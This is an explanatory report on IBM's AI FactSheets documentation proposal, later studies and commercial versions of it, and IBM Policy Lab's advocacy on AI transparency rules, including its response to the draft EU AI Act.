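# IBM's AI FactSheets and IBM Policy Lab's case for transparency rules

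## What IBM researchers proposed in 2018 and 2019

In August 2018, IBM researchers proposed that suppliers of artificial intelligence (AI) services voluntarily write documents called FactSheets. A FactSheet would record what a service is for, how well it performs, what harm it could do, how it resists attack, and where its data and models came from. Customers would read it before deciding whether to rely on the service. Companies were already selling ready-made AI functions, such as speech transcription, over the internet, but they had no common way of describing them to buyers.

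Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the idea in *FactSheets*, a 2019 article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. Thirteen of its fourteen authors worked at IBM Research, and the other had moved from there to Microsoft. A different group, IBM Policy Lab, later advocated to governments. IBM's 2020 post *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency* describes the lab as a forum for giving policymakers recommendations. The two groups had some contact, since Aleksandra Mojsilović co-wrote the article and co-signed the post.

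The paper went through three versions. Seven researchers posted the first in August 2018 as *Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity*. A February 2019 revision added "FactSheets" to the front of the title, and the journal article kept it there. IBM had already used the word in public by then. VentureBeat's report on the August 2018 launch gave "Supplier's Declaration of Conformity" as the formal name and quoted a blog post in which Mojsilović wrote of "factsheets for AI services".

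### Declarations and certificates

A supplier's declaration of conformity (SDoC) is a supplier's written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets a stated standard or technical regulation. The supplier runs the tests itself, whereas in third-party certification an independent body confirms that the product meets the standard. Suppliers in telecommunications, transportation and other industries use SDoCs.

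Arnold and colleagues take their main example from US rules for consumer products, which combine self-declaration with third-party testing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires manufacturers and importers to declare that their goods comply with the applicable safety rules. It accepts the company's own declaration for many goods, but requires children's products to be tested by a laboratory that it has accepted.

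In this example, whether the law requires a declaration and who does the testing vary independently. For AI, the researchers chose the least demanding option for both, at least initially. Suppliers would test their own services and choose whether to publish the results.

### What goes into a FactSheet

The article's appendix lists questions in five groups. In the first, the statement of purpose, the supplier identifies itself and explains what the service does, which algorithms it uses and what customers should do with the output. The supplier also says whether the output goes straight into another tool or a person looks at it first. This matters because the same error rate can have quite different consequences in the two cases.

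Arnold and colleagues next ask suppliers about basic performance: which datasets they tested the service on, whether an outsider could use those datasets to test it independently, which metrics they chose and why, and whether any third party has tested the service. They want suppliers to break results down by whatever categories matter to the expected customers, such as age group, region or gender, and to report ordinary engineering measures like response time and availability.

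The safety group covers unintentional harm. It includes fairness and explainability, which people do not always count as safety, because the researchers define making a service safe as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected error over some distribution of data, and machine learning tries to minimize it. Epistemic uncertainty arises mainly because the data developers have may differ in unknown ways from the data they ought to have used. This mismatch is "dataset shift" when the right data is what the service will meet in use, and bias when the right data would reflect a fairer world than the existing one. Explainability helps with both, because a person who can read a model may notice a quirk of the training data that will not hold elsewhere.

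The safety questions cover whether the supplier knows of possible bias or ethical issues, whether the people whose data it uses consented, and whether anyone harmed by the service can get redress. They also cover how the service performs on data unlike its training data and, if the supplier corrected for bias, how that affected other performance metrics.

Security covers deliberate harm. The supplier explains how someone could attack or abuse the service, which applications it does not suit, who can see usage data and what will happen after a breach. It also reports any checks against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker slightly alters an input to force a wrong answer. The last group, lineage, covers the records an auditor would want after something went wrong. The supplier names the training datasets, states whether they were created for this purpose, and describes how it trained the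 models, when it last updated them and how much performance changed as a result.

The researchers also set rules for keeping a FactSheet current. A supplier may add new test results but may not remove old ones. Any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet, and earlier versions stay unchanged. An auditor could then determine exactly what the supplier was running on a given date and what the supplier knew about the service at the time. Because this work is laborious by hand, the researchers expected software to fill in nearly the whole document while developers built and ran the service.

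Under these rules, a supplier cannot delete a bad result, but it does not have to record one in the first place. It may answer a question with "N/A" (not applicable) or with "Proprietary" if it wants to withhold the information, usually for competitive reasons. Arnold and colleagues write that a company selling fraud detection for health insurance claims might withhold the details of its algorithm, but should still be able to name the class of algorithm and supply sample outputs with explanations of the decisions behind them. They add only that more consequential applications will likely need more complete answers.

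### A worked example: fingerprint verification

The extended online version of the paper contains two FactSheets for invented services. One describes a fingerprint checker from a fictitious company, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services. The service takes a fingerprint image and an identity, and returns 1 if the image matches the one on file. It is intended for companies that make locks, for example for call centers. The result goes to the lock with no person in between.

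The company tested the service on part of FVC2002, a public collection of fingerprints. At the setting where false matches and false refusals are equally common, each occurs 3.7% of the time. The service refuses 6.0% of legitimate attempts when false matches are held to 1%, and 12.4% when there are no false matches. If 200 people clock in each morning at a warehouse with such locks, and the test figures hold, the strictest setting would turn away about 25 on the first try. Each match takes 0.44 seconds on average.

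The safety answers should worry this buyer more. The company states that people with a history of manual labor get poorer results, that people without fingerprints cannot use the service, and that it has no mechanism for redress. Using a different type of sensor leads to "extremely poor performance". To check fairness, the company tested the service on its own employees and other office workers in its building, who varied in age, sex and skin tone, and saw no systematic differences. But if manual labor wears down fingerprints, office workers are the wrong people to test. A warehouse operator can see this from the answers alone, so even a fairly thin FactSheet, if honest, gives the operator enough reason to reconsider.

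Much would still be unknown to a buyer. The company does not say how much worse the results are for manual workers. It answers "Proprietary" when asked how it trained the models, how it monitors them for declining performance, and when it last updated them, although it has already dated the current algorithm to April 2010. It sends someone to spot-check customers' installations every quarter but keeps the trend in those results confidential. No third party has tested the service, so the buyer has to trust the company's report that the service passed checks against two kinds of attack.

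Other gaps are easier to miss. The company evaluated on a held-out portion of the data, but the training data includes fingerprints from the same public series as the test data, so the 3.7% may not carry over to unfamiliar conditions. The company also lists the refusal rate at a 0.1% false match rate as one of its metrics but leaves it out of the results. A certifier would presumably have asked for the number, but under the proposal it is up to the customer to notice that it is missing. The researchers do say that they would expect a real supplier to answer in much more detail.

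### Datasheets, model cards and the case for documenting services

FactSheets were one of a few related proposals from 2018. In March, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) suggested that every dataset come with a document explaining why and how its creators made it and what uses it suits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which appeared after the IBM paper was first posted, described a record of one to two pages for a single trained model, with test results for different groups of people and for combinations of traits such as age and sex.

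In its FactSheet questions, IBM asks suppliers to attach a datasheet for each dataset that has one. Unlike FactSheets, datasheets and model cards have no security section. For datasheets, the gap may be small. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that they already include some of the relevant information and recommends adding only a few questions.

| | FactSheet | Datasheet | Model card |
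|---|---|---|---|
| Object described | An AI service, which may combine several models | A dataset | A trained model |
| Author | The supplier of the service | The creators of the dataset | The organization that releases the model |
| Intended reader | Customers, mainly software developers; also auditors and regulators | The dataset's creators and its users | Developers, users, policymakers and people whom the model affects |
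| Contents | Purpose, basic performance, safety, security, lineage | Motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution, maintenance | Model details, intended use, factors affecting performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results by group, ethical considerations, caveats |
| Security | A separate group of questions | No separate section, but some relevant questions | No separate section |
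| Version history | A new version for every change to the service; old results stay | Not a tool for version tracking, but an updated dataset should get an updated datasheet | A field for the model version; a new card with each release |

Datasheets and FactSheets also differ in purpose, which the table doesn't show. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to stop and think about each answer, ideally before collecting any data. IBM's researchers wanted to automate almost everything. Software can log a test result or a retraining date more reliably than a busy developer can, but it is harder to see how it could answer whether a service might interfere with someone's rights. Gebru and colleagues also found that product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one block, so they spread them through the datasheet. IBM's list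 keeps many of its ethical questions together under safety, which may make teams more likely to avoid them.

Others were already describing the parts of AI services, but Arnold and colleagues argue for describing the whole service because a developer who buys one sends it inputs and uses what comes back, and never handles the models or datasets inside. They add that the software developers who use a service often lack the expertise of the data scientists who build it, so they need the information in a standard form, much as shoppers need a nutrition label.

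The third reason is safety. A system built from safe components can still be unsafe, and it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. The paper does not illustrate this point, but one of its example services, which translates speech in one language into speech in another, can be used to do so. The service combines speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. The recognizer and the translator might each do well in their own tests, but the service might still fail if the translator's developers tested it on clean text and it now receives the recognizer's mistakes. A test of the whole service could reveal this problem, but model cards for the parts would not.

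Documenting a whole service is harder when a supplier builds on other companies' models, because it needs facts from those companies. IBM's researchers rely on market pressure to obtain them, as retailers press their own suppliers. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting tests of general-purpose AI models, calls the focus on services a key limitation because a service may combine several models. This criticism seems right for a reader who wants to know about one model used in thousands of products, but it does not apply to a customer choosing a service, the reader IBM's researchers had in mind.

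### A declaration without a standard

The comparison with SDoCs is weak in one respect. A supplier who signs an SDoC declares that a product meets a standard, and AI in 2018 had no agreed test standards. Arnold and colleagues more or less say so. Developers had no common measure of error, even within a single application area, and no common method of estimating it. Arnold and colleagues knew of no standard test for dataset shift, and they accepted that interpretability might never have a satisfactory quantitative definition. Mitchell and colleagues likewise noted that machine learning had no standard stress tests. A supplier at that time could use a FactSheet to describe what it had done but not to declare conformity to a standard, and two suppliers could write honest FactSheets for rival services without giving a buyer any way to compare them.

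The two invented examples show how much this depends on the field. Fingerprint verification had a public benchmark with its own metrics, so a buyer can compare Raj Kumar's 3.7% with a competitor's figure. The other sample FactSheet describes DataTrendly, a service that tracks trending topics on social media. DataTrendly reports each year on how well it predicted a set of popular topics, using data it releases itself. People who are not customers can check only that data.

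The researchers proposed that suppliers start using FactSheets before standard tests were ready. They did not want suppliers to choose the metrics and test conditions, since suppliers might pick the ones that made their service look good. Once standard tests existed, suppliers could refer to them instead of describing their own methods. The researchers thought the industry could avoid the burden of third-party testing if the specifications were precise enough for customers to reproduce the results.

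The researchers argued that FactSheets should be voluntary at first, because suppliers and customers still had to work out which questions to include and producers needed freedom to innovate. After surveying other industries, they associated compulsory outside testing with mature fields, where people have good grounds to think that the requirements track safety. Imposing it early, they argued, could "unnecessarily stifle" a young industry. They thought third-party certification might come eventually, but probably only for the highest-stakes applications, for regulated business processes and enterprise applications, and for the public sector. This exception is wider than it first sounds, since it would seem to cover lending.

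Mitchell and colleagues were less hopeful about standardization, and thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could formalize model cards enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model, deliberate or not. Because a card's quality depends on its creator's integrity, they recommended using cards alongside other tools, such as third-party audits. The same caution applies to FactSheets, which also rely on what suppliers choose to report about themselves.

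Arnold and colleagues argue that suppliers have a market incentive to publish FactSheets voluntarily. They note that customers often lack the expertise to judge competing AI services, and they cite the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons," in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only an average price, giving sellers of good products a reason to leave. A FactSheet would let a good supplier stand out. As more suppliers published them, peer pressure could make FactSheets a de facto requirement, as Arnold and colleagues say happened with Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient appliances.

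The argument has some force, but the comparison with Energy Star is generous to FactSheets. Energy use has an agreed unit and methods of measurement, which most of the properties in a FactSheet lacked. FactSheets also solve the lemons problem only if buyers can believe them. A customer might treat "Proprietary" as a warning sign, but that works best when a rival has answered the same question. Near the end of the article, the authors suggest a more practical incentive, which is to make a FactSheet the basis of a service level agreement, the contract that sets out what a supplier must deliver. A customer could then hold the supplier to its answers.

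The researchers also cite an objection to the voluntary approach itself from Paul Nemitz, who argued in a 2018 article on constitutional democracy and AI that industry's participation is welcome but should not stand in the way of legislation. They give his objection one sentence and do not reply to it. The two positions can be compatible, since a voluntary trial could settle which questions a law would later require suppliers to answer. But the researchers do not give a date or condition for ending the voluntary period.

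## What happened when developers wrote FactSheets, 2019 onwards

The sample FactSheets in IBM's original proposal described invented services. Hind, Houde and colleagues went to the people who build AI models to see how the format worked for real services, and reported the results in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019). Six of the paper's seven authors had also co-written the FactSheets article.

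They began by interviewing six data scientists about how they documented their work and what they might use a FactSheet for. One had inherited a model that did badly on new data and wanted to know how its makers had built it. Another had to explain a model's performance to a manager with no background in statistics.

Next, the researchers recruited nine developers from the wider company and gave each a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers. Each developer wrote a FactSheet for one of their own models, as if for a marketplace where users search for and compare models. They could add or drop questions. Six later answered a shorter list of ten questions in individual one-hour sessions with a researcher, who then asked the reasons for their answers.

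All nine developers considered FactSheets valuable, as did every interviewee except the most senior, who already had settled ways of working. But the six who tried the ten-question version still found it difficult and slow.

Part of the trouble was that developers forgot details of their work. For one FactSheet, the researchers needed to know how a data scientist had transformed the training data, a table of 1,000 rows whose columns had been reduced from 25 to 12. Finding out took several hours over two days, even though the data scientist was still available to help. The answer was in an old Python notebook.

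Bias was a harder problem because developers did not realize they were leaving anything out. Most assumed bias was not an issue for their model and wrote that the question did not apply, even when further questioning showed that it might. Hind and colleagues add that a developer who knows about bias metrics may simply report that the data contains no protected traits, such as race, without looking for features that correlate with them. The "N/A" option in the original proposal therefore looks risky, since a customer who sees "N/A" next to a question about bias cannot tell whether anyone checked.

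Several developers also worried about revealing proprietary details, and many found it hard to write without knowing who their readers would be. Testers and regulators need different information. Developers who knew their model well also tended to leave out what a newcomer would need. The researchers found only two areas where writers knew their readers. In human resources, a fixed group of managers approved updates to models that recommended salaries. In finance, separate teams wrote documents of around 100 pages for regulators whose criteria they already knew.

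The sample was nine developers from one company, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. But the details of such a small job were hard to recover even with its author available, so larger projects are unlikely to do better without a way to record facts as they arise.

### What software can record

The researchers found that much of the appeal of FactSheets came from a belief that software could fill in most of the important facts. Many platforms already calculate accuracy, and tools can log each change to the data and each training run as it happens. But only a knowledgeable person can state what a model is for, when not to use it, how someone might misuse it, or whether users might trust it too much. Developers found the limits of safe use particularly hard to specify.

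Hind and colleagues therefore proposed a shared repository where any development tool could post the facts that software can capture. For the other facts, they suggested hints and sample answers, and a guided series of questions wherever developers kept answering "not applicable". They also proposed templates that would select and arrange the facts for each type of reader.

### The seven-step method of 2020

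Templates became the center of Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*. By then the IBM team had made FactSheets for nearly two dozen models and had given up on a single list of questions for all of them. Its new method has a small "FactSheets team" inside an organization work out the questions in seven steps:

1. Find out who will read the FactSheet and what decisions they will base on it.
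2. Ask the people who will supply the facts what they know and could record.
3. Write a template, meaning the list of questions that each FactSheet must answer.
4. Fill in the template as a trial, to catch gaps and confusing questions early.
5. Have the people who did the work fill it in, each for their own part.
6. Show the result to readers in each role and ask what is missing, unnecessary or unclear.
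7. Repeat the process for other readers and purposes, such as regulators or sales staff.

Richards and colleagues illustrate the method with an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in photographs. IBM offered it in an open-source catalog, with a FactSheet that answers nearly the same ten questions as in the 2019 study. The questions suit a developer deciding whether to use the model.

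Suppose a city then builds the detector into a service that sorts residents' photos of graffiti and broken glass and sends out repair crews. An ethics review board has to assess the service. The board needs to know only the general class of model, but it wants much more detail about how the service handles residents' data and which photos it will get wrong. It also needs to hear about unfairness the developer might never consider. For example, if the model does poorly on crowded streets, the city may make more repairs in richer, less crowded neighborhoods.

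This flexibility makes FactSheets harder to compare. IBM had likened them to nutrition labels, which help shoppers partly because every package uses the same format. Richards and colleagues accept that organizations using their method will not arrive at a common template, though they expect standards to emerge eventually. Until then, two suppliers may answer different questions in their FactSheets.

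### The healthcare case study of 2022

*Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) describes a healthcare AI organization that tried the method on four models over three months. The organization finished FactSheets for a set of models that helped Medicaid fraud investigators find the relevant insurance policy text, and for a model, already in its 21st version, that predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay. It had only drafts for the other two, one that predicted surgical complications and one that identified people whose health would benefit from better social conditions.

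The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people, seven with the staff who made the FactSheets and ten with readers of the finished ones. None of the makers had training in user-centered design, but they managed to follow the method. One skipped the first step to save time, found that much of the content was wrong for its readers, and had to rewrite it.

Makers agreed in all seven of their interviews that the method would make their documentation more consistent. In five, they said it had revealed new needs, such as a field for a model's maturity. They said in only four that it had made useful documentation easier to create, and in only three that it had improved their documentation practices.

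Readers rated the FactSheets highly on all seven measures of quality, including completeness and clarity. Nine of the ten readers preferred them to earlier documentation, mostly because they no longer had to search through scattered files or ask around. The tenth already knew the model and its existing documents well.

Each maker spent between 6 and 24 hours on the work, including meetings. One finished FactSheet took at least 39 hours in total and the other at least 33, counting only the makers interviewed and not the readers they consulted. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that all documentation takes time and that this amount may not be unusual. The second team saved some work by starting from the first team's template.

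Seven of the ten readers still found something missing, and what they wanted depended on their jobs. A product manager asked for prices and existing customers, while a business analyst wanted to know which scores counted as good or bad. The reader responsible for regulation asked for known risks and what the team had done about them. Leaving these out is a serious omission in a document about a healthcare model.

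None of the template fields listed in the paper covers whether patients consented to the use of their data or how an injured person could get redress, although IBM's 2018 questions covered both. These omissions may reflect a more general problem, since all the participants worked for the organization, and a method that starts from its readers' needs can easily miss questions that matter mainly to outsiders. In *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, the 2021 version of their paper, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues did recommend involving affected communities, such as patients, but the case study did not test that advice.

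The study is decent evidence that a motivated team can write FactSheets that its colleagues like, but the favorable results should be discounted somewhat. All three researchers worked at IBM and had helped devise the method, and they had no comparison group that documented its models in another way. They asked people whether the FactSheets were useful but did not check whether the answers were accurate, whether anyone made a better decision because of them, or whether patients came to less harm.

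### From a public website to a governance product

IBM made the method public in 2020 on a website called AI FactSheets 360, which it described as a collection of guidance, examples and research papers for anyone to use. It is unclear whether the site is still online in late 2026. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, a form dated March 2025, links to it.

In December 2020, Dobrin (2020), an IBM executive, announced that the company would add a commercial version of FactSheets to its Watson software during 2021. Customers would choose a template, let the software collect facts as they built and ran their models, and produce reports for readers inside and outside the company. Dobrin gave the example of a telecommunications company that had been documenting its models by hand for regulators.

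Dobrin said in *A Nutrition Label for AI*, a 2021 BigDATAwire article about the product, that regulators and data scientists could read the reports, but that the reports were a little beyond a regular business user. IBM (2022) promoted automatic collection to data scientists as a way to spend their time on models instead of "writing lengthy model documentations".

In November 2023, IBM announced watsonx.governance, which combines the FactSheet software with tools for monitoring models and managing risk. FedScoop's *IBM envisions government, private sector uses for new AI ‘nutrition label’ tool* reports that the company presented it as a way for businesses and governments to meet the regulations they expected. IBM's *AI Factsheets*, part of the 2026 product documentation, states that IBM no longer supports the FactSheet software without watsonx.governance.

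That documentation describes factsheets, now in lower case, as records of a model's purpose and importance, its measured characteristics, and the events in its creation and deployment. According to an IBM help page from early 2025, once someone turns tracking on, the software records a machine-learning model's training data source and input format, along with its latest results for quality, fairness and drift (changes in data or performance over time). It also logs how many requests the model gets and how quickly it responds. The fairness results cover only the groups the company monitors, so developers who assume bias does not apply to their model could still miss it.

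Facts that only people can supply get less attention. IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases* lists the description of the business problem and the level of risk as optional fields. Companies can attach documents and add their own questions, so a careful company could include everything on the 2018 list.

The public cannot see factsheets by default. People need a role in the relevant project or workspace to view one, according to IBM's *Collaboration roles for governance*. Those who have one can export the factsheet as a PDF and share it with a customer or regulator, but an administrator can change which fields the report includes.

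### What changes when the reader is a colleague

In the original proposal, a supplier described its service to customers. With watsonx.governance, IBM's customers mostly describe their models to their own validators and approvers. This change solves some of the problems from 2019. The writer knows who will read the document, has less reason to hide proprietary details, and can answer follow-up questions. An approver can also block a model's deployment until the answers are good enough, whereas an outside buyer can usually only ask for better answers or choose another supplier.

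The original market argument no longer applies, because buyers cannot reward suppliers for FactSheets they never see. An internal record may also lack information that a customer would need. For an application that sends prompts to another company's foundation model, the help page lists only the model's name and provider under the foundation model heading. A reader would need another document to learn about the model's training data.

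The original rules required suppliers to keep old results, but in the product as IBM described it in early 2025, the factsheet keeps only the latest result in each category. If a team tests an application before launch and again afterwards, the second evaluation overwrites the first. The team can save the earlier version by manually exporting a report.

By 2026, IBM was also presenting documentation as only one part of governance. Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, wrote that companies could no longer rely on "isolated checkpoints or documentation alone". Both work on the product, so this is partly a sales pitch. Their plans include AI agents to help automate risk and compliance work, and this automation could extend to some of the questions that Hind and colleagues thought only knowledgeable people could answer.

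### The customer's version outside IBM

The FactSheet for customers has survived in US local government. The GovAI Coalition, which state and local governments formed in 2023, asks vendors to complete its 23-question *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. The coalition credits IBM's project as a heavy inspiration for the form and warns vendors that their answers may become public. The form keeps IBM's questions about training data, bias and poor operating conditions but has no separate questions about security.

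The form includes a sample FactSheet from a fictitious company that sells an audio classifier. When asked how the city can report bias or poor performance, the company describes a web portal that shows the system's "impact on transit performance". This does not answer the question, and it seems to have been written for a different product. Sacramento County kept the sentence in its own version of the form. The coalition mainly reviews vendors' forms for completeness, so an answer like this would presumably pass.

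*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how the form works in practice, drawing on interviews with 19 people from vendors and public agencies and a review of 39 completed forms. Agencies wanted the form to help them check products and assess risk, but vendors often treated it as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. Their answers often lacked the detail about design, testing and governance that agencies needed to make a decision. Vendors withheld detail because of legal risk and competition, and because they had little to gain from disclosing more.

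This is probably the closest thing to a trial of IBM's original idea, and its results are mixed. Hundreds of vendors have used the form, partly because the coalition requires vendors to submit one before joining, so the demand for FactSheets that Arnold and colleagues predicted can arise when enough buyers act together. But the answers have not yet been frank. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation with a vendor and relying on tests or outside evaluation for the assessment.

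## How IBM Policy Lab argued for disclosure and explanation, 2020 to 2022

IBM started lobbying for AI transparency rules while its researchers were still working out how to write a FactSheet. Its policy group, IBM Policy Lab, quietly began work in November 2019, according to VentureBeat, and formally launched in January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, hosted a panel there with a White House aide, the chief executive of Siemens and the head of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that had issued AI principles.

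Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, both members of IBM's government affairs team, ran the lab. The White House had just told federal agencies to avoid burdensome controls on AI, while the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, was considering binding rules for high-risk sectors. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) reported that IBM had been working with the Trump administration on AI regulation since the previous summer and had advised a European expert committee that warned against unnecessarily prescriptive rules.

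### Precision regulation

The lab published its main proposal, *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), to coincide with the launch. In it, Hagemann and Leclerc argued that it was "past time to move from principles to policy". They wanted rules to depend on the risk of a particular use of AI rather than apply to the technology as such. Software that helps decide who gets a loan would face far more demands than software that suggests songs.

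IBM Policy Lab divided responsibility between "providers" and "owners" so that each duty would fall to whoever has more control over the possible harm. Roughly, a provider develops or supplies an AI system and an owner puts it to use, though one organization can do both.

A company would first assess the risk of its own system. It would consider how much harm the intended use could do, how far the system acts without a person, and how heavily the people using it rely on it. Five duties would then apply, more or less strictly depending on the result:

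1. Appoint someone to answer for trustworthy AI, such as a lead AI ethics official.
2. Assess high-risk uses in more depth, document the assessment in detail and keep it for auditors.
3. Disclose the purpose of the AI system ("Don't hide your AI").
4. Make sure the system can explain conclusions that significantly affect individuals ("Explain your AI").
5. Test for bias, robustness and security, both before release and afterwards, and fix what the tests find.

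A weakness of this scheme is that the company rates the risk of its own systems. A system rated low risk needs only a fairly cursory assessment, so an auditor would find the thinnest records where the company had underestimated the danger.

The essay also gives governments a smaller role than its title suggests. Hagemann and Leclerc thought companies could test for bias by following agreed standards, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Governments would bring people together to write the standards, support test facilities and perhaps offer some liability protection to companies that certified to the standards. Anti-discrimination law would apply to automated decisions as it does to human ones.

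IBM's press release, reprinted by MC Press Online as *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*, also proposes government spot checks on companies' testing for higher-risk uses. The essay doesn't mention spot checks, so it is hard to know how firmly IBM was committed to them.

IBM also published a poll in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "precision regulation" of technology, while fewer than 10% in either region wanted broad regulation. The figures are weak evidence of public opinion, because IBM paid for the poll and "precision" is a flattering name for one of the options.

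The FactSheets researchers wanted suppliers to answer a long list of questions voluntarily, at least at first. The lab's Hagemann and Leclerc thought governments should normally require disclosure from many companies that create, distribute or sell AI, but they were much vaguer about what it should cover.

### Notice, documentation and explanation

"Don't hide your AI" mainly means a duty to tell consumers and businesses what an AI system is for. Hagemann and Leclerc say, however, that low-risk uses might not need the same disclosure as riskier ones, and that companies would not have to reveal source code, trade secrets or other intellectual property.

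"Explain your AI" covers systems whose decisions or recommendations could significantly affect individuals. Such a system should be able to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. To make this possible, organizations would keep audit trails for their input and training data. Owners and operators would also publish, "as appropriate", documentation that consumers could understand, with information such as confidence measures and error analysis. Much of this would fit in a FactSheet, which IBM's researchers had proposed 17 months earlier, but the essay does not mention FactSheets.

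This duty combines two kinds of information that serve different purposes. Suppose a self-employed gardener applies for a $10,000 loan, and the bank refuses because a scoring system it bought gives the application 580 points, below the cutoff of 600. The gardener could receive any of three things.

The first is a notice that software scored the application. It might prompt the gardener to ask for a human review, but it does not indicate what went wrong.

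A FactSheet would describe the system and be the same for every applicant. It might state that the supplier trained the system on 200,000 past loans, only 3,000 of them to self-employed people, and that the system wrongly rejects 6% of creditworthy salaried applicants but 14% of creditworthy self-employed applicants. The gardener would learn that the system is less reliable for self-employed people, but not whether it was wrong in this case.

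An explanation would cover only the one decision. Perhaps the gardener's income varied too much over the past year, and a second year of accounts would have lifted the score above 600. The gardener can act on that. But an accurate explanation could still leave out that the system makes more than twice as many mistakes about self-employed people.

In a response to the UK's competition authority, written in or after July 2020, IBM treated documentation and explanation separately. It noted that a refused loan applicant will want the main reasons and a way to reverse the decision. For this it offered a separate set of software tools, AI Explainability 360, and it presented FactSheets as a way to document models. OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023) describes an example FactSheet that IBM wrote for a model that predicts mortgage approvals.

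In the researchers' proposal, the supplier gives the FactSheet to the bank, which could read the figures and send self-employed applicants to a loan officer. In their essay, Hagemann and Leclerc ask the bank to inform its customers but do not specify what the supplier must give the bank. Audit trails don't fill this gap, because a record of the training data is useful to an investigator but does not show which facts about the gardener lowered the score.

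### FactSheets in IBM's advice to governments

The lab began using FactSheets in its advocacy later in 2020, the year the researchers published their seven-step method. Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics, and Aleksandra Mojsilović wrote IBM's post *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, which presents FactSheets alongside the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist that organizations use to evaluate their own AI systems. The European Commission's expert group on AI, which included IBM, had just finished ALTAI. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a critical report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, points out that nearly half of the expert group's 52 members represented businesses.

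Rossi and Mojsilović asked governments to consider coordinating internationally on good practice, building consensus on standards for "transparency by documentation", recognizing in any regulation that developers and consumers need different information, and explaining how transparency tools could help regulators protect the public. They did not ask any government to make FactSheets compulsory. They also wrote that a FactSheet is flexible and is not meant to disclose proprietary information about an algorithm.

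FactSheets are flexible, which makes them hard to compare. It also makes them hard to write into law, because a regulator has to know which answers are missing. The request for standards was therefore the most useful of the four requests.

IBM made its most direct recommendation in September 2021, to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was starting work on voluntary guidance for managing AI risk and had asked for suggestions. IBM (2021) referred NIST to the AI FactSheets 360 website and attached the researchers' paper on the seven-step method. It argued that the method could help with more than documentation, because a team deciding what to record about a model must also decide what to measure to judge its risks.

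The submission defined transparency as sharing information about how a system was designed and developed. Its examples included who has access to the data and how the system performed in tests for accuracy, robustness and bias, which would cover the error rates in the gardener's case. The definition excluded source code and trade secrets. IBM defined explainability separately, as a system's ability to give reasons for its predictions in terms a person can interpret.

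But IBM advised NIST to settle practical questions first, such as how to assess risk, and to connect them to explainability and transparency later. It also thought reporting should focus on what users need to get the most value from an AI system's output in the work they are accountable for, which describes the bank's loan officer better than the gardener.

NIST then published a draft, and in April 2022 IBM (2022) commented on it without mentioning FactSheets. IBM wrote that it "favors transparency over restrictions or overly prescriptive requirements". It suggested that NIST include transparency about whether people are interacting with AI and how the output of those interactions will be used. In the loan example, this would give the gardener a notice that AI was used and possibly a sentence about how the bank used the score, but not the error rates or the reason for the refusal.

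The omission may not mean much. In 2021 NIST had asked for useful tools and methods, while in 2022 it mostly wanted comments on a text it had already written. IBM spent much of its response on other matters, including a request that NIST adopt IBM's terms "provider" and "owner". But NIST also asked which practices or standards it should add to a planned companion document, and IBM offered to contribute something in the future instead of naming FactSheets. At the least, FactSheets were not among IBM's priorities that spring.

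### IBM's response to the draft EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It required suppliers of high-risk systems to show before sale that they met detailed requirements, and set lighter transparency duties for systems such as chatbots. Schyns gives an estimate that 10 to 15% of AI systems would count as high risk. Most others would face no new obligations.

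This was close to what IBM had requested, and IBM welcomed the approach in its 2021 submission to the Commission. It supported the bans and the duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, which it called a right. This right applies to a customer talking to a chatbot, but a system that scores a loan form in the background may not count as interacting with the applicant.

IBM objected to several of the Act's stricter provisions. It said the requirement that data be "free of errors" was impossible to meet, and proposed that companies vet their data according to industry standards. It opposed requiring that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limits, because a developer cannot guarantee what someone else will understand. It also did not want the Act to treat every use of AI in employment as high risk. The first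 two objections seem like fair criticisms of the wording.

The company also wanted to delete a provision that would let market regulators request source code. In 2020 the lab had said that companies need not publish their code. Extending that limit to regulators is harder to justify, because a law can require officials to keep the code confidential. IBM argued that regulators would not need the code. That is often true of machine learning, where a system's behavior depends largely on its data and training. But an investigator who suspects that a supplier's account of its system is false might need to read the code, and deleting the provision would have removed that option in every case.

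IBM's most far-reaching request was about who has to comply. The draft put most duties for high-risk systems on the "provider", meaning the company responsible for putting the system on the market or into service. IBM asked the Commission to add that suppliers of software tools, components, pre-trained models and data "should not be considered providers". This mattered to IBM, which told the Commission that many of its products are general-purpose tools that customers use to build their own systems.

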